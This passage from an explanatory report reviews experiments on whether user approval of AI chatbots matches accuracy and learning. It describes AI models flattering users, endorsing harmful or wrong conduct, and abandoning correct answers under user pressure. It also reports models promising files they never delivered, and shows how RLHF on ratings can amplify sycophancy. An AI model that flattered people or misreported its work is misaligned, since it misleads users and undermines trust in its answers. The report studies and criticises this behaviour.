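Other experiments found that learning and approval rose together. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly allowed some undergraduates to use AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision. All the students then took a test without AI, and another a week later. Those who had used AI scored higher on the first test, kept a smaller advantage on the second, and reported enjoying the work more. Contractor and Reyes think these students learned more partly because they enjoyed the work and partly because they spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. If so, a question about enjoyment would have measured part of what made the tool effective.

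The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. This fits the results from Turkey, but it is weaker evidence than the overall comparison, because only access to AI was randomized. Students chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in the topic.

Kestin and colleagues ran a randomised crossover study in a Harvard physics course, in which students used both a carefully designed AI tutor and the course's usual classes, in random order. KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time* reports that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. Students' own reports of the experience were also favourable. The study had fewer than 200 students and measured learning straight away.

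*Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, another randomised crossover study, compared a chatbot tailored to the curriculum with medical students' usual way of preparing a case and found a similar result.

| | With the chatbot | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Written preparation, marked by staff (out of 12) | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| Group discussion, marked by staff (out of 16) | 14.9 | 13.7 |
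| Later memory test (out of 2) | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Students' rating of their own understanding (out of 5) | 4.3 | 3.9 |

The chatbot had better results on all four measures, although the difference in the memory test narrowly missed statistical significance. Its advantage in group discussion was three times as large for one case as for the other, so a trial with different cases might give a noticeably different figure.

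In these three studies, a school that relied on students' opinions would have made the right choice, but students may not be able to tell when AI is helping them learn. They gave favourable reports in the studies where AI raised their scores, and in Turkey they noticed no harm when it lowered them. Students who rate every tool favourably will be right whenever the tool helps, even if they can't tell whether it does. To find out whether students' opinions are informative, researchers need to compare tools that help with tools that don't, as Bastani and colleagues did.

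### The public and health advice

A chatbot that can produce the right answer can still fail to help the person who asks. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read up to two descriptions of a medical problem, written as though it were happening to them. They chose one of five responses, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named any conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right response for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

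The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, such as the National Health Service's. Participants with a chatbot did not know which model they were using.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
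|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group was no better or worse than the chatbot users at choosing the right response, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

Bean and colleagues looked for where the models' knowledge got lost. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out needed information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations. But they typically mentioned about two conditions, only a third of which were correct, and the conditions users chose were correct only slightly more often. Small changes in wording could also change the advice.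 When two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar terms, the chatbot sent one to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants also rated how much they trusted language models, in general and for medical purposes, and how likely they were to recommend them to family and friends. These ratings are poor measures of satisfaction with the advice in the experiment because they cover language models as a whole. Someone might recommend chatbots because they write good emails. The trial is much stronger evidence about performance than about whether users' approval matches it. One participant's explanation, "the AI seemed pretty confident", shows how an opinion can form without any check on the facts.

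The comparison is also a reason not to generalise from testimonials about chatbots identifying conditions that doctors had missed. However, the participants were not ill, and the scenarios covered mostly common conditions. A person with a rare disease and months to ask questions might benefit more from a chatbot than the participants did.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Designers can change how much an AI tool helps without changing the AI itself. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) examined designs meant to stop people from accepting wrong suggestions. The researchers asked 199 online workers to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions that were deliberately wrong a quarter of the time.

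In the simple designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once, sometimes with a statement of the AI's confidence. The other designs were meant to make people think first. One showed the suggestion only on request, one after a 30-second wait, and one after the person had given an answer. Each participant tried two randomly chosen designs and rated them from 1 to 5.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
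|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "I trust this AI's suggestions" | | 3.91 | 3.72 |

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their over-reliance on the AI. The average ratings fit that description, but the designs that made people think did not differ significantly from the other kind of AI design in how much people liked or trusted them. People did rate the designs that made them think as significantly more complex.

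The better evidence for a trade-off comes from correlations. People who liked and trusted the AI more did worse on the questions it got wrong. But because trust wasn't assigned, those who trusted the AI more may also have been less interested in the task or less sure of their own knowledge. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a less pleasant design would make anyone more careful.

People preferred having the AI to working without it, and they performed better with it over the whole task. Their ratings conflicted with their performance only on the questions where the AI was wrong, which matter most when errors have serious consequences.

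The figures for all questions also hide something the two kinds of design traded against each other. With the AI wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time when it was right and they saw its suggestion at once, compared with 67% when they had to think first. If e is the AI's error rate and people's behaviour stays the same, the expected success rates are

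suggestion at once: 0.72 × (1 − e) + 0.08 × e

made to think first: 0.67 × (1 − e) + 0.27 × e.

Showing the AI's suggestion at once and making people think first work equally well when the AI's error rate, e, is about 0.21. If the AI is wrong one time in twenty, showing its suggestion at once is better, 69% to 65%. If it is wrong half the time, making people think first is better, 47% to 40%. These are rough calculations from rounded averages, and people might become more careful with an AI that was often wrong. A user who has seen only a few answers doesn't know e, and she can't work out from a rating which method is better for her.

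### Professionals as judges

Much professional work has no answer key to score it against. One compromise is to have people in the relevant occupation judge the results without knowing who produced them. *GDPval*, an OpenAI study by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), used this method. It collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing accounts or designing slides. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task would take an expert about seven hours. Every model received the same tasks, and for a subset of 220, other experts compared the models' work with a human professional's.

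These judges could check more than Arena's voters can, because they had the source files and knew the standards of their trade. An accountant, for example, could trace a figure back to its spreadsheet. The judges spent over an hour on each comparison and had to give detailed reasons. By their account, Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not fully followed the instructions, and Gemini and Grok often promised a file but didn't deliver it. A casual voter might notice that a file was missing, but probably wouldn't notice a wrong formula in a spreadsheet.

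The verdict is still partly a matter of taste, because judges considered style, layout and appearance as well as correctness. At the time, GPT-5 was especially strong on accuracy and Claude Opus 4.1 on appearance. Claude came first overall, with judges rating 47.6% of its work at least as good as the human's. An employer who cares mainly about correct calculations might reasonably have chosen GPT-5. But presentation matters too. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares, and a client would have had good reason to complain about them. When the researchers instructed GPT-5 to check its work and layouts more carefully, the black squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

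The blinding was also imperfect, because a model's writing style could reveal its identity. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. OpenAI was testing its own models against competitors, so these clues could have skewed the results if the judges had favourites, although a competitor came first.

Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. To see what that implies, imagine that one piece of work in each pair really is better, that ties never happen, and that each expert independently picks the better one with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

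q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71,

which gives a q of about 82%. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time, which is a good reason for the three judges that Patwardhan and colleagues used for each piece of work. The calculation doesn't apply if experts disagree because their tastes differ, since there is then no right answer for the majority to find. Nor does it help if all three share a preference for handsome slides.

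AI models can do some of the judging. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model that agreed with experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than experts agreed with each other, but they don't consider it a full substitute. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses an AI judge for its main analysis of the same kind of task, and reports that three AI judges gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time. That agreement shows that the judges are fairly consistent, but they could still be wrong, because models trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes.

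Even an expert who judges perfectly is assessing only the finished document, not whether the client accepted the accounts or whether an employee working with the model would have produced better ones.

### What experiments cost and what they miss

Such experiments are expensive when experts judge the answers, but they can be cheap with ordinary users. Testing one model on GDPval takes 1,980 expert comparisons, nine for each of 220 tasks. At an hour each, that is about a year of full-time work, although experts can save time by ranking several models' answers together. By contrast, paying the 1,298 people in the health trial £2.25 each cost about £2,900, and gift cards for the 243 programmers cost about $3,600. Researchers also have to build the software and write the tasks, but they can reuse both. *The RealHumanEval* released its platform so that others could test new models on it.

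Bean and colleagues got misleading results when they replaced the participants with simulated ones, which would be cheaper still. A language model playing the patient named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. The scenarios that simulated patients found easy also did not tend to be the ones that real people found easy. Ordinary medical exam questions were no better at predicting how real people would do. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

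Small samples are a more serious problem. The imaginary firm whose programmers got 60% of tasks right with one assistant and 70% with the other would need about 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if each person did one task. To detect a two-point difference, it would need more than 9,000 per group. An experiment with 30 people per model will miss most differences between good models, so finding no difference is poor evidence that the models are equal. Arena has millions of votes and can distinguish models that are much closer together.

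A small experiment's uncertainty is visible in its wide confidence interval, whereas a huge log of ratings can look precise and still be biased. Researchers can also get more information from each participant by having her try both models on different tasks, so that her own skill cancels out. But using one model may affect how she performs with the other. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial of Google's LearnLM in UK classrooms, raises this concern about the human tutors who supervised the model. They may have picked up ideas from its messages and used them in sessions without it, which would make the measured difference too small.

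People also drop out of experiments, but a controlled trial lets researchers see whether this has biased the comparison. In the health trial, 101 people left after the researchers had assigned them to one of four groups. Each group lost between 20 and 30 people, with no sign that any model had caused people to leave.

The tasks in these experiments are narrow. The programmers worked on 17 short problems, and even GDPval leaves out work that involves talking to colleagues or finding out what the client wants. But narrow tasks have answers that someone can check, and a researcher can choose ones that resemble a particular buyer's work. A bank that wants help with spreadsheets learns more from 50 spreadsheet tasks than from a survey about everything, though it can't assume that the model that does best on them will also be best at drafting letters. *The RealHumanEval* found only suggestive evidence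 that AI cut the time for data tasks by about a quarter and made algorithm puzzles slower.

Short experiments can miss effects that build up or fade. The health trial ended with a decision about an imaginary illness, and the maths exams came straight after practice. However, the timing of a measurement can matter more than the length of the study. Bastani and colleagues found the harm to learning within a 90-minute session because they took the AI away before the exam, whereas a year of practice grades would have missed it. Contractor and Reyes added a second test a week later. For longer effects, the LearnLM trial paper recommends giving each student the same kind of support throughout, following them for several months and using outside exams.

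The hardest objection to answer is that the models are out of date by the time the results appear. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5. The students in Turkey used GPT-4 in 2023. Neither study is therefore suitable for choosing a chatbot today.

Some findings may still hold for newer models because they concern the users. Patients will probably keep leaving out important symptoms, but a newer model might ask better questions. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many experiments, found no significant difference between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4, or between shorter and longer studies. That is mildly reassuring, although real differences could have gone undetected, and both models are now old.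 Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users more or only widen the gap between what the model knows and what its users get from it. The only way to find out is to repeat the experiment with newer models. Developers are in the best position to do this because they can test a model on volunteers before releasing it.

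## Experiments on whether people prefer flattering answers

The experiments with programmers, students and members of the public compared tools that differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the ratings which feature people liked. Other researchers have varied how much a model agrees with its user. They collect ratings of the answers and also measure a second outcome, such as whether the user wants to apologise after a quarrel, or whether the model keeps to a correct answer under pressure.

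### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how much 11 models agree with people. They used requests for personal advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and statements about harmful or dishonest acts. For the advice and the statements, another AI model labelled each reply by whether it explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done or planned, or did neither. The endorsement rate is the number of endorsements divided by the total number of endorsements and rejections. For the Reddit posts, each model had to give only a verdict for or against the writer.

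| What the user wrote | Endorsed by humans | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts | No comparison | 47% |

The paper's headline finding, that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is ambiguous. Taken literally, it would mean a rate of about 58% on the advice requests, which is 1.49 times the human rate of 39%. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave the counts for each model in a preprint with the same title, and these show that the gap is in percentage points. The models' rates on the advice requests ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and about 2.2 times as high. The 49 is probably the average of the gaps for the three sets of text, which were 48, 51 and 47 points.

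These rates leave out replies that took no side, which were the majority for both humans and models. Across all replies to the advice requests, the models explicitly endorsed the user about 25% of the time, compared with about 12% for humans. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 did so nearly 40% of the time, while the two least affirming models were close to the human rate. The typical reply was therefore less one-sided than a figure of 87% suggests.

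The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. In one post, the writer had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park with no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". But any mistake a model makes on such posts counts as siding with the user, even if the model would have been equally lenient towards the other party.

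Naveed and Fain used a test that handles this problem better. They gave a model each of 1,591 disputes twice, once as told by each party. With no special instructions, the model told both parties they were not at fault in 25% of the disputes. Some disputes may be nobody's fault, but the rate rose to 63% when they instructed the same model to please the user, and fell to 19% when they told it to judge claims on their merits.

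### Advice after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written a Reddit post and that the forum had judged them to be in the wrong. One post involved a man who announced his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either took the writer's side or said the writer was in the wrong. One experiment also varied the reply's tone, and in the other, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply.

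In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. They were randomly assigned a version that treated their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Afterwards, they rated how far they had been in the right. They also rated how far they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves, and the researchers combined these three ratings into one measure of willingness to repair the relationship.

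The table shows the effect of reading or talking to the agreeing version, in points on roughly seven-point scales. For the experiment that varied tone, it shows the results for the neutral, machine-like replies.

| | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, varied author | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
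| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

People therefore gave better ratings to the version that left them less willing to make peace. Their willingness to make peace was 28%, 21% and 10% lower with the agreeing version, while their willingness to use the model again was 13% higher in both the live chat and the experiment that varied tone. There is also some evidence from messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement.

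The experiment that varied the named author shows that a label alone can change approval. An AI system wrote all the replies and the wording was identical, but participants who thought the author was a person rated the quality 0.64 points higher and were more willing to come back. The label made no detectable difference to how much the agreeing reply changed participants' judgement of the dispute.

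The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral condition, so every participant got either agreement or disapproval. The results therefore can't show whether flattery raised the ratings or criticism lowered them, or whether flattery made people less willing to apologise than they would have been without advice. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral condition and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

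Another limitation of the live chat is that the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody established who had been in the wrong. The critical version disapproved of everyone, including people who had done nothing to apologise for. The chat therefore shows that an agreeing model changes people's views of their own conflicts, but not that it makes those views less accurate. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because the forum had already judged who was in the wrong, though its verdicts reflect the norms of one online community.

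Ordinary chatbots seem to be closer to the agreeing version. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations without the special instructions, both endorsed the user at rates much closer to the agreeing version's than to the critical version's.

### One model with four sets of instructions

Naveed and Fain did include a neutral condition. Their model, GPT-5.4-mini, took on one of four personas:

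- The *objective* persona put accuracy ahead of agreement and changed its position only for a good reason.
- The *baseline* persona had no special instructions.
- The *soft-sycophantic* persona began by affirming the user and raised any concerns gently.
- The *hard-sycophantic* persona never told users they were wrong, even when its own knowledge said otherwise.

The researchers measured accuracy under pressure by having each persona answer questions about common misconceptions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for another answer. Separately, 200 people talked with one of the personas about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard.

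| | Correct under pressure | Correct without pressure | Satisfaction compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | 81.9% | 53.0% | |
| **Baseline** | 59.6% | 54.3% | +0.64 |
| **Soft-sycophantic** | 44.7% | 53.6% | +0.47 |
| **Hard-sycophantic** | 8.7% | 53.6% | +0.52 |

(The two accuracy columns come from different sets of questions, so they should be compared down each column rather than across. The satisfaction figures are points on a five-point scale, adjusted for differences between participants.)

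The personas had about the same knowledge, since they did equally well when nobody argued with them. They differed in how readily they gave up a correct answer. By the end of the first two turns, the hard-sycophantic persona changed its answer on 86% of questions, compared with 29% for the objective one. Yet users were least satisfied with the objective persona. Naveed and Fain call this the accuracy-approval gap.

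The accuracy gap depends on how hard the user pushes. In a milder test, where the simulated user only questioned the model's answer, the hard-sycophantic persona wrongly changed its answer 15.4% of the time and the objective persona 4.2%. That is a difference of 11 points, compared with 73 in the harsher test. These tests also reward stubbornness, because the simulated user argues for wrong answers. They don't measure whether a model would accept a valid correction, which a good assistant also has to do.

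Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their study can't show whether people would prefer a less accurate answer to a more accurate one if they saw both together, because it measured accuracy and approval in different tasks.

They also measured what users gained from each persona and found little difference. In the policy discussions, people changed their opinions at similar rates with all four personas. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the baseline, but the evidence for an overall effect on confidence was borderline after correction for the number of tests. Lower confidence could be a benefit if people had been overconfident, but nobody measured whether they were.

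In the separate email task, 198 people wrote a draft, asked their persona for feedback and revised it. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the baseline. Their emails improved by 0.34 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.29 for the baseline and 0.24 for the hard-sycophantic persona. After adjustment for the quality of the first draft, the final scores were almost identical, with margins of error of about 0.15 points. The emails were simple complaints about headphones and a noisy neighbour, so there may have been little for honest feedback to improve. Still, a company that chose the objective persona based on these results would accept a measured drop in user satisfaction without evidence that users wrote better emails.

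### When more flattery earns no more approval

Neither sycophantic persona was rated significantly higher than the baseline on respect, trust or satisfaction, and the baseline had the highest average satisfaction. If people simply liked flattery, the most flattering persona should have had the highest ratings. One reason it didn't may be that the baseline was already very agreeable. When a user said that she really liked a piece of work, the baseline's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that were not ties, slightly more often than the hard-sycophantic persona's.

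There may also have been little room for improvement, because the baseline already averaged 4.41 out of five. With about 50 people per persona, the margins of error on satisfaction were between a quarter and a third of a point. The study could easily have missed a small preference for extra flattery.

A much larger experiment found that people liked a chatbot less when it flattered them more. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recruited 1,510 people and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill or choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot instructed to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning", or no chatbot.

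The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and the instruction increased this to 59 points. But participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less keen to have it again, though the evidence for this is weaker. For 1% of participants, their answer about having it again decided which chatbot they got in a later conversation, which makes it a better measure of demand than a rating with nothing at stake.

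Conlon and Schwardmann also measured the effect on decisions by comparing people who initially leaned in opposite directions. In an invented example, people leaning towards generosity send the stranger $2.00 without a chatbot and people leaning against it send $0.50, a gap of $1.50. If talking to a chatbot changes these amounts to $1.80 and $0.70, the gap shrinks to $1.10 and choices become less polarised. If the chatbot only strengthened everyone's leaning, the gap would grow.

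In the experiment, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's choices vary). It also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, on tasks with a correct answer. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed by Conlon and Schwardmann had expected the chatbot to widen the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann favour the explanation that the chatbot flattered people but also told them things they had not considered, and that the information outweighed the flattery. When the chatbot was made more sycophantic, people's choices were about as polarised as they were without a chatbot.

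This qualifies the warning from the experiments on quarrels, because an agreeable chatbot can still be better than no chatbot, a comparison Cheng and colleagues did not make. But the findings on approval conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared different amounts of agreement.

| Comparison | Study | Which one users preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Model that agrees, against one that disapproves | Cheng and colleagues | The one that agrees |
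| Ordinary model, against one told to put accuracy first | Naveed and Fain | The ordinary one |
| Ordinary model, against a very sycophantic one | Naveed and Fain | No detectable difference |
| Ordinary model, against a more sycophantic one | Conlon and Schwardmann | The ordinary one |

All four rows are consistent with approval rising as a model moves from disapproval to ordinary agreeableness, then levelling off or falling. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation people like best. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average. If they are right, a developer who follows ratings has little reason to make today's models more or less flattering.

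The subject matter may also explain some of the difference. In many of the 30 decisions, participants could earn a bonus for a good answer, so an adviser who only agreed with them was of little use. Someone describing a quarrel with her sister has no such incentive, and she may want to protect her reputation, or at least her self-image.

Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied conversations about four divisive political issues and found no effect of standard models on people's attitudes. Models told to be sycophantic, or the opposite, sometimes shifted those attitudes. Naveed and Fain emphasise that the sycophantic conversations made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and they cite the study among those in which people preferred sycophantic answers. The two descriptions are compatible if the effects came from models that were unusually sycophantic.

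### The parts of flattery that people like

Another reason for mixed results is that "sycophancy" covers several kinds of behaviour. In three studies reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on a list of statements. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's view without questioning it), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please), and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation).

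The researchers then compared these ratings with readers' opinions of the chatbot. The table shows the correlations from the last two of the three studies. A correlation of 1 would mean that two ratings rise together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.

| | Trust | Intention to use | Quality of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uncritical agreement** | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.07 | −0.08 and 0.00 |
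| **Obsequiousness** | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.18 and −0.23 | −0.27 and −0.33 |
| **Excitement** | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.32 | 0.26 and 0.26 |

Readers thought better of enthusiastic chatbots and worse of grovelling ones, while agreement made almost no difference. This could help explain why instructing a model to flatter more does not reliably raise its ratings, since the instruction may add both enthusiasm and grovelling, and their effects could cancel out. The correlations are modest, though, and do not establish that enthusiasm caused the better opinions, because a reader who liked a chatbot for some other reason may have described it as enthusiastic.

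The readers were also judging how a chatbot treated somebody else. People may like a model agreeing with them even if they are indifferent when it agrees with a stranger. The scale is therefore good evidence that people dislike obvious grovelling, but only weak evidence that they don't care whether a model agrees with them.

### Three explanations for the gap

The gap between accuracy and approval could arise because people like being agreed with, dislike a blunt tone, or fail to notice errors. All three explanations may be partly true.

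The best evidence that people like agreement comes from the live chats about real conflicts. Cheng and colleagues told both versions of the model, including the critical one, to stay polite, respectful and empathetic. Participants still rated the agreeing version nearly half a point higher for quality. Agreement may also matter without flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Sun and Wang (2026) found it increased people's trust in an AI model during conversations about self-driving cars.

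Bluntness probably explains some of the gap in Naveed and Fain's study. They told the objective persona to skip unnecessary praise, push back directly and keep its answers short, and told both sycophantic personas to be warm. Tone and agreement therefore changed together, and the researchers say they cannot separate the two. Users marked the objective persona down by 0.71 to 0.81 points for respect, more than for satisfaction or trust, which may be a sign that its bluntness affected the ratings.

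The experiment on quarrels that varied tone offers more direct evidence. In the neutral tone, the critical reply about the pregnancy announcement told the man that his actions were "poorly thought out" and that such insensitivity probably explained his sister-in-law's distance from the family. The warm version gave the same verdict "as a friend would" and ended with encouragement. The regression results in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues imply these effects of agreement in each tone:

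| Effect of agreeing rather than disapproving | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +2.00 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.55 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.22 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.26 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | −0.02 |

When the replies were warm, agreement increased approval much less, but it changed people's judgement of the dispute as much as before. This suggests that a model could tell people they were wrong and lose little approval if it did so kindly. The evidence is tentative because the differences between the two columns have wide margins of error. After correction for the number of tests, the published paper reports a significant difference only for trust in the model's integrity. Participants were also imagining someone else's dispute, and a friendly tone may soften criticism less when people's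 own conduct is being criticised.

The remaining explanation is that people want accuracy but judge it by what they already believe. Someone with a mistaken view would then rate the flattering answer higher even if they didn't want flattery.

Some evidence suggests that users mistake agreement for a fair assessment. After the live chats, 7% of people who had talked to the agreeing version spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had talked to the critical one. In the experiment that varied the named author, Cheng and colleagues also found that agreement had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. By contrast, readers in the study by Rehani and colleagues easily distinguished a chatbot instructed to flatter the user from one instructed to challenge them, rating the two 3.8 and 2.2 out of five on average for obsequiousness.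 Perhaps flattery is easier to see when someone else receives it, although no study here has tested this directly.

Errors do more harm when the user is trying to solve a problem. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues (2026), *Invisible Saboteurs*, as evidence that sycophantic help can keep people from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. For example, a novice who is wrong about why her program fails may thank a model for agreeing with her and then spend an hour fixing the wrong part.

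### An experiment that would separate them

The explanations are hard to tell apart because most of the experiments change agreement, tone and apparent accuracy together. A better design would use questions with known answers and ask each participant for her own answer first. Chance would then decide three things:

- whether the model agrees with her or argues for another answer (the correct one, if hers is wrong);
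- whether its tone is warm or blunt;
- whether she sees the correct answer before she rates the reply.

A simple model of her rating is

R = m + aA + tW + kP.

Here A is 1 if the reply agrees with her, W is 1 if it is warm, and P is 1 if it looks correct to her. Each is otherwise 0, and m is the rating when all three are 0. The values a, t and k measure how much she values agreement, warmth and apparent accuracy. If she hasn't seen the correct answer, a reply looks correct to her when it matches her own, so A and P are equal and we can only estimate the total effect of agreeing with her, a + k. Once she has seen the correct answer, P is 1 only if the reply matches it. If her own answer was wrong, agreeing with her instead of giving the correct answer changes the rating by a − k. Half the sum of these two effects is a, and half the difference is k.

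The table shows invented ratings from participants whose first answer was wrong. In each column, only one explanation is true, it is worth 0.7 points, and m is 3.5.

| The model's reply | People like agreement | People dislike bluntness | People take agreement for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees warmly | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Corrects her bluntly | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Corrects her warmly | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
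| Agrees warmly, correct answer shown | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Corrects her warmly, correct answer shown | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

A study that compared only warm agreement with blunt correction would find the same 0.7-point gap in every column, close to the 0.64 points in Naveed and Fain's study. Making the correction warm closes the gap only if bluntness caused it, and showing people the correct answer reverses their preference only if they had mistaken agreement for accuracy.

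The experiment would have to be fairly large. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, researchers need almost 400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points. They need more to detect whether one factor changes the effect of another. They should also compare replies only within a group that has seen the correct answer or within one that has not, because people who have just learned they were wrong may give any reply a lower rating.

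Developers would need a different remedy for each result. If the problem is bluntness, they can make corrections kinder and keep using ratings. If people mistake agreement for accuracy, developers can ask for the rating after the user has had a chance to find out whether the advice was right. But if people knowingly prefer a reply that agrees with them to one that is correct, neither change will help, and developers will have to measure accuracy separately.

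## What happens when models are trained on approval

Developers use ratings to train models as well as to compare them. A mild preference among raters can then become a strong tendency in the next model. In the experiments on flattery, people often rated an agreeing answer above a disapproving one. Whether training passes that preference on depends on how developers collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and adjust the main model to increase its reward.

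### From comparisons to a reward

In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer y a score, r(y). Developers usually fit these scores to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which Arena uses to rank whole models:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

Suppose that 62% of the time, raters pick an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects her. The reward model fits those choices best if it scores the agreeing answer 0.5 higher, since 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) is about 0.62. The best fit is the same whether raters found the agreeing answer kinder, believed it, or didn't read the other one.

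### How optimisation changes the answers

The developer then trains the main model to produce answers with high scores, but with a penalty for moving too far from its old behaviour. The standard goal is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new, old).

KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the old ones, and β is the price of moving away from them. The best solution is

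new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A small β makes change cheap, so it means strong optimisation.

The case with only two kinds of answer shows where the exponential comes from. Let p be the share of the old model's answers that are sycophantic, s the share in the new model, and d the extra reward that sycophantic answers earn. Apart from a constant, the developer maximises

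s × d − β × [s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))].

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

s / (1 − s) = p / (1 − p) × e^(d/β).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of a sycophantic answer by e^(d/β). The table shows the share of answers that are sycophantic after training, if 30% were before.

| Reward for sycophantic answers | Weak optimisation (β = 1) | Strong optimisation (β = 0.25) |
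|---|---|---|
| 0.5 more than other answers | 41% | 76% |
| The same | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 less than other answers | 21% | 5% |

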